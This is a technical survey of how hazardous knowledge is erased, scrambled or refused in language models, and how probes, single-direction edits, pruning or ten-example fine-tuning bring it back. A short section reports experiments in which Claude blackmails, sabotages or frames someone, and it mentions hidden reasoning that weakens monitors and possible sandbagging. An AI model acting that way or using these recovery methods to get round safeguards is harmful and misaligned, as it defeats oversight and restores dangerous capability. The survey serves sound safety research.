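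He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out two more limits. LEACE equalises the means only on the data used to compute the edit, so new inputs may not be fully guarded. A concept hidden across a whole population can also remain detectable within subgroups. They applied LEACE to chest X-ray data to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that if the two labels are associated, no edit can achieve linear guardedness both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis.

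Hazardous knowledge fits this framework awkwardly because LEACE requires a concept with labelled classes, such as gender. A developer could label texts as virology or not virology and hide that distinction, but each fact about virology would be a separate concept with its own labels. The theorem has been more useful as an example of a guarantee than as a tool for removing dangerous subjects.

### Readers that aren't linear

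*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that linear guardedness at the last layer may not be enough, even though a language model's final step from activations to word scores is linear. The model then turns those scores into probabilities and chooses among many words, and that step isn't linear.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and fall into four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane. The concept has one value in the top-right and bottom-left clusters and the other value in the other two. Both values have the same mean, so a linear reader can't recover the concept. But a classifier with four possible outputs can learn to identify the quadrant, which determines the concept. The paper proves that a downstream classifier with only two outputs can't leak the concept this way, under certain assumptions, whereas one with more outputs can sometimes recover it almost completely.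 The two-output result doesn't cover a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of words.

Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to hide concepts from nonlinear readers as well. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Roughly, HSIC adds up how strongly smooth functions of the activations can correlate with smooth functions of the concept. In the example with classes A and B, x doesn't correlate with the class but x² does, so HSIC is above zero. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only when the activations and the concept are statistically independent, in which case no reader can do better than guess.

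Obliviator trains a small network to transform the activations over several rounds, lowering their HSIC (a measure of statistical dependence) with the unwanted concept while trying to preserve other information. On BERT, it reduced the accuracy of a range of nonlinear probes for gender or race to about chance. The best earlier methods had left the probes 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and setting.

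This erasure also makes other information harder to read. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports that by the time Obliviator had made gender close to unreadable in the BERT biographies, accuracy on professions had dropped to about 61 percent when it could use the profession labels and 56 percent when it couldn't. The size of the loss depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss with activations from a more capable model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, when the profession labels were available. They suggest that more capable models keep the two kinds of information better separated.

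Simai and colleagues reduced the loss on BERT too. They train one network to compress an activation x into a new representation z, and a second network to rebuild x from z and the concept label. The training objective is

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, concept),

where λ sets the balance. Because the second network receives the concept separately, z doesn't need to contain it, but z does need to contain everything else. At the same level of gender leakage, this kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent. They also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, then z retains as much of the original information as any concept-free representation could. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is itself independent of the concept. It describes an ideal result, and training on a finite sample may not reach it.

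*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the rest, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations might encode the concept like a cipher, and an editor who can't decode it can't find what to remove. The newer results don't settle this, since they cover only the probes the researchers tried. They also concern hiding gender and race, which have a few values each. Hiding a body of technical knowledge is a much larger task.

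### Scrambling activations on hazardous text

The methods that researchers have applied to hazardous knowledge give up on exact guarantees. They fine-tune the model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless to its own later layers. One of these is RMU, which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP. As Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write it, RMU minimises

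E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here h(x) is the activation vector at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀(x) is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model. E is the average over the forget set or the retain set, u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c is a constant that sets the length of the target vector. The first term pushes the activations on every hazardous text towards the same arbitrary point. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

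The first version of the WMDP paper used a forerunner called contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT). CUT used the difference between the model's activations when told it was a novice in a subject and when told it was an expert, rather than a random direction. Li and colleagues updated only three layers. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP from 65.5 to 29.3 percent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent in cybersecurity. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test. General knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, but scores in introductory virology and computer security dropped steeply.

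Linear probes trained on half of the WMDP questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half, at every layer of the treated model. An automated search for jailbreak prompts extracted the answers to two test questions from untreated Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the treated model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

Dang and colleagues explain why a model writes gibberish after RMU. The chosen layer outputs roughly c·u + ε, where ε is a small error, whichever hazardous question the model has received. The later layers therefore compute much the same word scores each time, plus some noise. Because the scores barely depend on the question, the model has little confidence in any word and writes something wrong or meaningless. The right value of c depends on the layer, because activations usually grow longer in later layers and training fails to converge if they are longer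 than c. Dang and colleagues fix this by setting c in proportion to the activations' original length.

If the first term of the loss reached zero, every hazardous text would have identical activations at that layer, and nothing reading that layer could distinguish them. In practice some error, ε, remains. Dang and colleagues treat ε as random noise in their analysis, but the loss doesn't require it to be random. It could still depend on the answer, and a probe could pick this up even if ε were small, because it can subtract c·u and magnify what is left.

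### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues build on RMU with a method they call circuit breaking. It drops the random target and pushes the activations on harmful text away from what they were originally. The term for harmful text is

max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activation vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with zero stops the training from pushing any further than that. A second term penalises the distance between old and new activations on the retain set. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts to an equal balance. Zou and colleagues also tried versions with a random target, but found that this one gave the best balance of robustness and preserved ability and needed less tuning.

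A model that already refuses harmful requests won't enter the states that the method is meant to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from their examples and trained on the harmful answers alone. The retain set contained ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for one of the models, examples of proper refusals.

They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaging over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. For Mistral-7B the rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for a version trained against known attacks. For Llama-3-8B it fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent. Conversational quality hardly changed. Some of the attacks directly manipulated the model's inputs or activations, which customers can't do when the model is hosted for them. But one attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request,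 still succeeded against Mistral 23.3 percent of the time.

Rotating an activation vector by a right angle doesn't destroy any information. Suppose the activations had two coordinates and training replaced every harmful (a, b) with (−b, a). The new vector is always perpendicular to the old one, so the loss is zero, yet anyone who knows the rule can undo the change. The model's later layers would fail because they were trained to read (a, b), but a probe trained on the new activations would do as well as one trained on the old ones. Real training probably causes a messier change, though a rotation like this is enough to satisfy the loss.

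### Why people call these methods unlearning

RMU has "unlearning" in its name, and researchers routinely compare it with NPO and gradient difference, although those two methods act on the probabilities of the model's answers.

The label has several sources. RMU, like other unlearning methods but unlike LEACE, uses a forget set and a retain set and changes the weights permanently. The treated model also looks ignorant, because it scores near chance on WMDP instead of refusing to answer. When the linear probes failed, that seemed to confirm that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues wrote on the WMDP project's website that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge from the model "altogether". Zou and colleagues likewise describe circuit breaking as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs.

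But both loss functions specify what the activations should be when the model processes certain text, without referring to what the weights contain. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes RMU's aim more accurately as scrambling the activations on hazardous data and leaving them unchanged on everything else.

### What remains in the hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues studied how much a treated model's activations still reveal. Besides capping what can reach the output, their theorem sets a minimum for what the last layer's activations contain. Along some direction in the activations, let s be the part that depends on the answer and let τ² be the variance of the random noise. Assuming that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the answer and the prompt, the activations contain at least

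½ log(1 + N(s)/τ²)

of information about the answer. N(s) measures the strength of the signal, and equals its variance if the signal is also Gaussian. The cap on the output is ε² · Var(s), where ε is the unevenness in the word scores.

Suppose the signal is Gaussian with variance 15 and the noise has variance 1. The activations then contain at least two bits about the answer, enough to pick one of four equally likely options. If ε is 0.01, only about 0.002 bits can reach the output. Training can shrink ε by adjusting the final layer alone, which leaves the signal in the activations as strong as before. Another readout of the activations might then recover the answer even though the final layer can't.

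To see whether this happens in practice, they attached a probe to the activations at each layer of a treated model. Each probe was a new output layer that started as a copy of the model's own. They trained each probe to write out the answers to 80 percent of the forget-set questions, then tested it on the other 20 percent. The earlier linear probes only had to choose among four options, and a treatment can defeat that kind of test by changing the order of a few candidates at one position. A probe that writes freely has many more ways to reveal what the activations contain.

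The experiments used three benchmarks. TOFU tests whether a model has forgotten biographies of invented authors, and the team used 400 questions about 20 of them with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. MUSE-News tests whether a model, in this case LLaMA2-7B, remembers the exact wording of news articles and the facts in them. For WMDP biology, the team turned the multiple-choice items into open questions for Zephyr-7B and had another language model grade the answers.

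On TOFU, nearly all the treated models revealed more through the probes than through their outputs. On MUSE-News, NPO cut word-for-word recall in the output from 56.3 to 0.3 out of 100, but probes at several layers still recovered a significant amount of the original wording. NPO reduced factual recall in the output only from 63.7 to 41.3, so the model still produced many of the facts without any probe.

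On WMDP, the two kinds of test ranked the methods differently. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2 percent, compared with 42.5 for NPO and 41.6 for SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, but the free-writing probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. The models treated with NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference revealed almost nothing in their own answers, but the probes recovered substantial content from them too.

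Some of the probes' answers may have come from their own training rather than from the model being probed. On TOFU, for example, a probe that has learned the answers to sixteen questions about an invented author might guess the answer to a seventeenth. Probing a model that had never seen the forget set would show how much this matters, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't include that comparison. The probes' training is less likely to explain the gap between RMU and the other methods, because the probes for all of them trained on the same answers.

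### Training against the probes

If probes can find what a treatment leaves behind, a developer can include them in the treatment. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), which minimises

L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe.

The first two terms are a standard unlearning objective, with NPO as the forget term. L_probe is the average loss of probes trained to extract the forget set as well as they can from several layers. Because L_probe is subtracted, the model improves its objective by increasing the loss of even the best probes. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

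The results are better than those of earlier methods, though not by as much as the paper's summary suggests. On TOFU, the PARS-treated model's answers matched the forgotten facts 13.0 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 for NPO, 17.4 for RMU and 26.7 for the untreated model. After brief fine-tuning on forget-set material, PARS and NPO tied at 20.4. On MUSE-News, fine-tuning brought word-for-word recall back to 26.8 with PARS and to 41.3 with SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist such relearning. The corresponding scores for factual recall were 45.3 and 50.1. The PARS scores are about 35 and 10 percent lower than the SAM scores, whereas the summary gives reductions of 61 and 19 percent.

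Much of the knowledge was still easy to extract. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each MUSE-News question and checked them for leaks, PARS scored 80.6 and the untreated model scored 96.4. On TOFU, PARS scored −104.6 on a statistical test for memorised text, while the other treated models scored between −3.1 and −6.3. The paper counts a lower score as better forgetting, but a model that had never seen the text would be unlikely to assign it such a low probability. Such an extreme score could also reveal which material the developer had tried to hide.

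PARS added about two hours to training runs that had taken one or two hours, and needed 15 to 50 percent more memory. Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't test it on WMDP, so its effect on hazardous knowledge is unknown. PARS trains against one kind of probe at a few layers, and a different kind might still detect the knowledge.

### New readers

The main objection to inaccessibility as a target is that a developer can only show that certain readers fail, and somebody can always build another. Anyone with the weights can do so by fine-tuning the model, which changes both the layers that produce the activations and the layers that read them. If a treatment has only moved the knowledge to an unfamiliar place, fine-tuning can train the later layers to read it there. RMU leaves most of the network unchanged, and that part may still be able to process virology once the scrambled layers work again.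 This fits Deeb and Roger's conclusion that RMU mostly hides information.

Defenders of inaccessibility can reply that customers of a served model can't build a new reader for its activations. Only the rest of the model reads them, and the developer controls that. A probe at layer 28 that could recover an answer doesn't help these customers if the model's own last layers can't recover it. The developer therefore needs to defeat one known reader on every prompt that customers might send. This is still demanding, because a treatment developed on one set of texts may not work on requests in another language or an unusual form, but it is much easier than defeating every possible reader.

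The reply fails if the weights are stolen or published. Customers who can fine-tune a served model are a harder case. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider let the customer fine-tune, then apply unlearning again before serving the model. The provider would also keep an untreated version for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, so the full capability would stay on its servers, as it does with GRAM.

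## The case for training the model to decline

With non-use, the developer leaves the knowledge in a single model and trains it to answer some requests and decline others. Sorting can then wait until a request arrives, whereas a provider that keeps an untreated model for virologists and a treated one for everyone else has to sort its customers before they ask anything.

Determined users can get round trained refusals. The case for accepting that risk depends on how much a developer would lose by removing the knowledge from the model.

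### Knowledge that doctors and defenders need

Knowledge of virology helps people develop vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues for hard limits on what models may do, but acknowledges that a capable model often has to retain knowledge that carries risks. For example, a doctor treating a poisoning needs to know what the poison does and at what dose, and someone defending a hospital's network needs to know how intruders get in.

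Skills are even harder to separate. To find a flaw in a program, a programmer reads the code and works out what would happen if an input were longer or stranger than expected. The work is the same until the last step, whether the programmer means to repair the flaw or exploit it. Ordinary code, bug reports and patches teach this skill, so a developer has no obvious set of documents to filter out, and a model without it would probably be a poor programmer. Refusal training can target only the last step, so that the model explains and repairs the flaw but declines to write an attack on somebody else's system.

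A model's ability to reason also makes removal harder. Suppose a dangerous fact C follows from A and B, both found in ordinary textbooks. To keep a model from being able to work out C, a developer would have to remove A or B, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or somehow train it not to make this one inference. A model trained to decline only has to detect that it is about to reveal C. Siddiqui and colleagues list this sort of recombination as an open problem for removal, though they think controls on the deployed system are the best remedy.

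A model may need to know a subject to notice dangerous requests about it. If it understands why a certain laboratory step matters, it can spot a worrying request that contains none of the usual alarming words. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment is evidence against this for whole subjects, but not for finer distinctions within a subject. A policy of helping with vaccines while declining to help make a virus more dangerous requires a distinction within virology, so the argument still looks sound in that case.

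Refusals can also depend on who is asking and why. A hospital that builds a service on the model can state in its instructions that the users are clinicians, and the model can then discuss overdoses more frankly than it would with an anonymous teenager. However, the model can't check who is asking or why, because it has only the text it is given, so reliable information about identity has to come from the organization running the service.

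Finally, a refusal policy is easy to change. If a model refuses too many biology students' questions, the developer can fine-tune it again on a small dataset. If a training data filter turns out to be too loose or too strict, the developer has to pretrain the model again.

### How a developer trains refusals

The developer starts with a written policy and a collection of prompts. Some are requests for things the policy forbids, and others are harmless but sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a program that has frozen. A person or another model writes a refusal for each forbidden request and a helpful answer for each harmless one. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss, −log π(y|x), on these responses. Without the harmless prompts, the model tends to also refuse requests it ought to answer.

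The next stage is training on preferences. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person or an AI system marks the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses many of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score well. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the reward model may misjudge situations unlike those in its training data, and that the main model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

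Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. Call the preferred answer a and the rejected answer b. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of it from before this stage. DPO minimises the average of

−log σ( β · [ log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)) ] ),

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much likelier the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the gap between them grows.

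A shorter form makes the behaviour easier to see. Let k be the factor by which the odds of a over b have risen since the start. The loss for one comparison is then

log(1 + k^(−β)).

At the start k is 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes a refusal a thousand times more likely and a harmful answer a thousand times less likely. Then k is a million and the loss is about 0.22. Small changes at each token can produce a factor this large, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The strength of the push is proportional to 1/(1 + k^β), so it has dropped to about 40 percent of its initial value, and it keeps falling as k grows.

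### What the loss leaves alone

The loss depends only on the ratio, so it would be the same 0.22 if the refusal had become ten times *less* likely and the harmful answer ten million times less likely. The model might well then produce some other response. Developers therefore often keep the loss on written answers as a second term.

The DPO loss also depends on the weights only through the probabilities the model gives to particular answers to particular prompts. Suppose two models give identical probabilities to every answer in the training set, but one has lost its knowledge of virology while the other has kept all of it and tends to decline requests that look hazardous. Both models have the same loss, so DPO can't favour the one that has lost the knowledge.

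Training also starts from a model with the virology in place and changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss. Linking "this request looks hazardous" to "begin a refusal" probably takes a much smaller change than dismantling knowledge spread over many weights. The harmless biology prompts in the same training run also discourage erasing that knowledge, because the model needs much of it to answer them well. Refusal training could still erase some knowledge, but only as a side effect of changing the weights.

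Prompts outside the training set don't affect the loss. If every forbidden request in the set is a short question in English, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a long forbidden task in another language. The model may still refuse that task, depending on how it generalises.

DPO is closely related to NPO, the unlearning method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers. If the refusal's probability stays at its original value, and r is the harmful answer's probability divided by its original value, the DPO loss becomes log(1 + r^β). Multiplying this by 2/β gives the NPO objective. NPO is in effect half of a preference loss, and like DPO it does not measure what remains in the weights. This helps to explain why Roger finds such unlearning techniques so close to refusal training.

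Jain and colleagues gave this picture of fine-tuning an influential name, the "wrapper", in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They studied small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as counting the symbols in a string, where they could check what the network was computing. After fine-tuning on a different task, a network often appeared to have lost its original ability, but the ability was usually intact underneath a small learned change, the wrapper. Pruning a few components or training the network a little further brought the ability back.

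Those were toy networks, and leading developers now run much longer and more varied training after pretraining, so the wrapper account is only a guess about current models. Later work on full-size language models has mostly supported it. Siddiqui and colleagues cite several results to support their view that training on demonstrations or preferences mainly suppresses a capability. This can be an advantage for someone who wants legitimate users to keep the knowledge, since the vaccine researcher gets a model that still knows virology.

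### One model with two kinds of access

Anthropic currently sells its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the release, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

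Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 85.1 percent on a protein-design task. On a test of general scientific research, where the page gives scores for both models, Fable got 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3. If the weights are identical, the public model contains, behind its safeguards, everything Mythos can do in a network or a laboratory.

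Most of what the product page describes happens outside the model rather than through refusal training. When a safeguard flags a query to Fable, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model to answer. In most applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5. Fable doesn't have to decline anything for this to work. If Fable and Mythos share their weights, any refusals trained into Fable are also in Mythos, so the difference between them must come from the surrounding system.

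Trained refusals and outside filters both leave the knowledge in the model, but they fail in different circumstances. Refusals are part of the weights, so someone who stole the model would at first get one that declines, but without the filters, which would still be on the developer's servers. A filter can use information the model doesn't have, such as whether the customer has passed a verification check. It also still works when a clever prompt has got the model to comply, provided the filter recognises the output.

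Filters are easy to revise too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Because this change was to the safeguards around the model, it is little evidence of how easily a developer could change trained refusals as precisely. It may be harder to reduce over-blocking this much when the blocking is spread through the weights.

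For a developer that keeps its weights private, non-use in practice means training the model to decline some requests and running it inside a system that decides which users get which answers. Removable modules such as GRAM's could produce similar tiers of access by changing which weights run. Anthropic's arrangement needs no special pretraining, but it needs filters to catch what the model fails to refuse.

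### How far trained restraint carries

Refusal training covers a finite set of examples, so its success depends heavily on whether the model also holds back in situations the developer didn't include. The most detailed recent evidence concerns a related problem, misconduct by the model when nobody has asked for harm. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which Claude could reach a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

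They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and didn't give in. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on new transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of this data brought it to about 1 percent.

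A different dataset worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Its examples show a user facing an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving thoughtful advice, so none of them show an AI resisting temptation. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate went back up to 19 percent.

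Training on scenarios similar to the original ones reduced misconduct in the original scenarios but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

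When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training against harmful requests used plain conversations, and the resulting restraint didn't extend reliably to tasks where the model used software tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to prompts containing harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. Training on these prompts improved the model's conduct in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios faster than training on the plain versions, even though the model never needed the tools. Variety in refusal examples therefore seems to matter, even when it has no obvious connection with the behaviour being tested.

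This doesn't necessarily mean that teaching reasons would also make refusals of users' requests more robust. A model that has a chance to blackmail someone can usually see that doing so would be wrong. But when a user asks about a toxin, the model may have to guess the intentions of a stranger who may be lying, and it can't determine those intentions from good values alone.

Other researchers disagree about how well such training generalises. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These claims, too, are mainly about the model's own conduct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, are more hopeful. They had AI agents devise training methods against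 ten failures, one at a time. The failures include deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, the last of which concerns misuse. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The two accounts can both be right. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and they tested whether a remedy for one known failure also worked on new forms of it. Lindsey's complaint is about character, which ought to guide a model in situations that nobody has listed. Refusing to help with pathogens is closer to the problem Chen and colleagues studied, since the developer knows what it wants the model to decline. But people trying to get around the refusal will search for situations that the training examples left out.

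Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That weakens a common safeguard for non-use, which is to read what the model writes and intervene when it starts on something dangerous. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more work into monitors that read activations directly. Non-use may have an advantage over treatments like RMU for this kind of monitoring. If a model still represents virology normally, a monitor can read those representations, whereas scrambled activations might show that the topic is hazardous but little about what the model was working out. A drawback of non-use is that a model that can withhold an answer could also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

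### Whether some limits should ignore context

Siddiqui and colleagues think training a model to decline mixes up two goals, alignment and capability control. They define alignment as getting a model to follow people's intentions and values. That depends on context, because an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. They define capability control as setting limits that apply in every context. Detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, for example, would be off limits whoever asked and whatever reason they gave. Refusal is attractive because it is flexible, but they distrust that flexibility because users can give false reasons to a model that weighs reasons.

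They add that developers who treat capability control as a by-product of alignment will concentrate on training the model and neglect other ways to intervene. They want controls on the training data, on the weights and activations, and on the deployed system, so that each can make up for failures in the others. They also conjecture that most of the loss in usefulness people blame on alignment comes from capability control. They point to models that refuse harmless requests, but offer no experiment that separates the two effects.

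A defender of refusal can answer that a developer can train a model to refuse a few things in every context and use discretion elsewhere. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves cite Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, in support of absolute prohibitions. Trained prohibitions aren't guaranteed to work, but their paper acknowledges that the classifiers that filter prompts and answers aren't either. The firm guarantees they have in mind are mostly about actions, such as whether a model can reach a bank account, and don't easily extend to whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous.

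Absolute limits also require someone to decide where the line goes. This is fairly easy for a short list of extreme requests, where few legitimate users lose anything, but hard for most of virology and nearly all of software security. Siddiqui and colleagues list dual-use knowledge among their unsolved problems. Where the line is hard to draw, somebody or something has to judge each case, and a model that understands the subject is a reasonable candidate.

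They answer the opposite objection, that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is so interconnected, by arguing that making misuse harder is worthwhile even if a very well-resourced attacker would still succeed. The same argument can be made for refusal, which stops people who ask plainly and give up. The provider of a served model has other ways to deal with those who persist.

The defence is much weaker for open-weight models, where Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data is the most robust protection available.

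## How much fine-tuning it takes to bring the capability back

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can try to undo any of the three treatments by training the model further. Researchers have done the same to test how easily a capability returns. In one experiment, fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored most of the capability. In another, models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The results differ partly because of the treatments and partly because of the fine-tuning data.

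Suppose a model fails a virology test, then passes it after a researcher fine-tunes it on papers that contain the answers. The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have just learned it from the papers. If the model instead passes after fine-tuning on cookery recipes, the knowledge must have been in the weights already, because the recipes contain no virology.

A failure to recover has to be read the other way round. A model that still fails after the recipes may only have needed different recipes, so the result says little. A model that still fails after long training on the answers themselves is hard even to teach, which is what a developer publishing weights would like to see. (An attacker doesn't care whether a capability was revived or learned afresh, as long as it works.)

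### Ten harmless examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of treatments applied after training in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: one treated with RMU, which scrambles activations; one treated with NPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers; and one trained with DPO to refuse. RMU's developers had published the first version, and Łucki and colleagues made the other two.

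A model that refuses a multiple-choice question normally gets no marks, even if it knows the answer. The researchers therefore ignored what the model wrote and counted the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and doesn't overlap with the hazardous material. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 25.

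| | Untreated | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology after treatment | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Best reading from an intermediate layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) after treatment | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

After fine-tuning on ten examples of ordinary biology, the RMU model regained about 92 percent of the accuracy it had lost, the refusal-trained model 80 percent and the NPO model 66 percent. General-knowledge scores changed by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. Ten examples of ordinary biology can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions about hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in all three models.

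The RMU version recovered the most capability, although the right answers were hardest to read from its activations. The third row shows results from the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations of earlier layers to see which answer scores highest. This did little better than guessing at any layer of the RMU version, but found the right answer almost half the time in the refusal-trained version.

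The likely explanation is that RMU scrambles activations into nearly the same vector for every hazardous question. This leaves little for a probe to detect, but it also means that a single correction can repair the damage for every question. Łucki and colleagues showed this by cancelling one direction in the activations at each layer without changing the weights. Accuracy rose to 64.7 percent, slightly above the untreated model. The same kind of edit raised accuracy to only 45.1 percent for the NPO model and 50.7 percent for the refusal-trained model.

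They also looked for the weights responsible for the suppression. Removing 0.9 percent of the weights in the RMU model raised its accuracy to 54.0 percent, while removing 2.0 percent in the NPO model brought its accuracy to only 40.4 percent. A refusal-trained model seems to compute the answer and override it late, which would explain why the logit lens can read the answer.

Łucki and colleagues see the slower recovery after NPO as a sign that it removed the capability more deeply. Some of the difference may come from general damage, since NPO lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points and a weaker model will also do worse on WMDP. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because refusal training did more of it and yet more of the capability could be recovered afterward.

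The refusal training in this experiment was also unusual. The team had GPT-4 write questions from hazardous papers and trained the model to prefer a stock refusal to the correct option. This directly makes correct answers on the tested subjects less likely, much as NPO does. Commercial refusal training covers far more kinds of request, so 57.0 percent is a poor guide to how a commercial model would respond to the same ten examples.

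### Retraining on facts that don't help with each other

General biology might still contain hints about the test questions. Deeb and Roger tried to rule this out by choosing facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Retraining can restore the model's general tendency to answer such questions, but it can't teach the model the 157 answers.

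They did this mainly on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years, a version of WMDP with the overlapping questions taken out, general-knowledge subjects grouped to share as little as possible, and random birthdays for invented people. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on the retain set. Their measure was

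recovery rate = (accuracy of the treated model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88 percent with every method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing also gets some answers right. If the original model scores 60 percent, a model that knows nothing and guesses has a recovery rate of 42 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent then corresponds to a score of about 53 percent, or roughly four fifths of the original's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge had still come back.

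Two checks support the method. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and its accuracy got no higher than 31.2 percent, so the retraining facts reveal little about the test facts. They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent.

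The one exception was when the team taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied gradient difference or wrong-answer training. The recovery rate then stayed below 35 percent, though with RMU it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts that researchers must first fine-tune into the model, so they may make a method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

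A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts were gone, either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of the facts might not uncover the rest.

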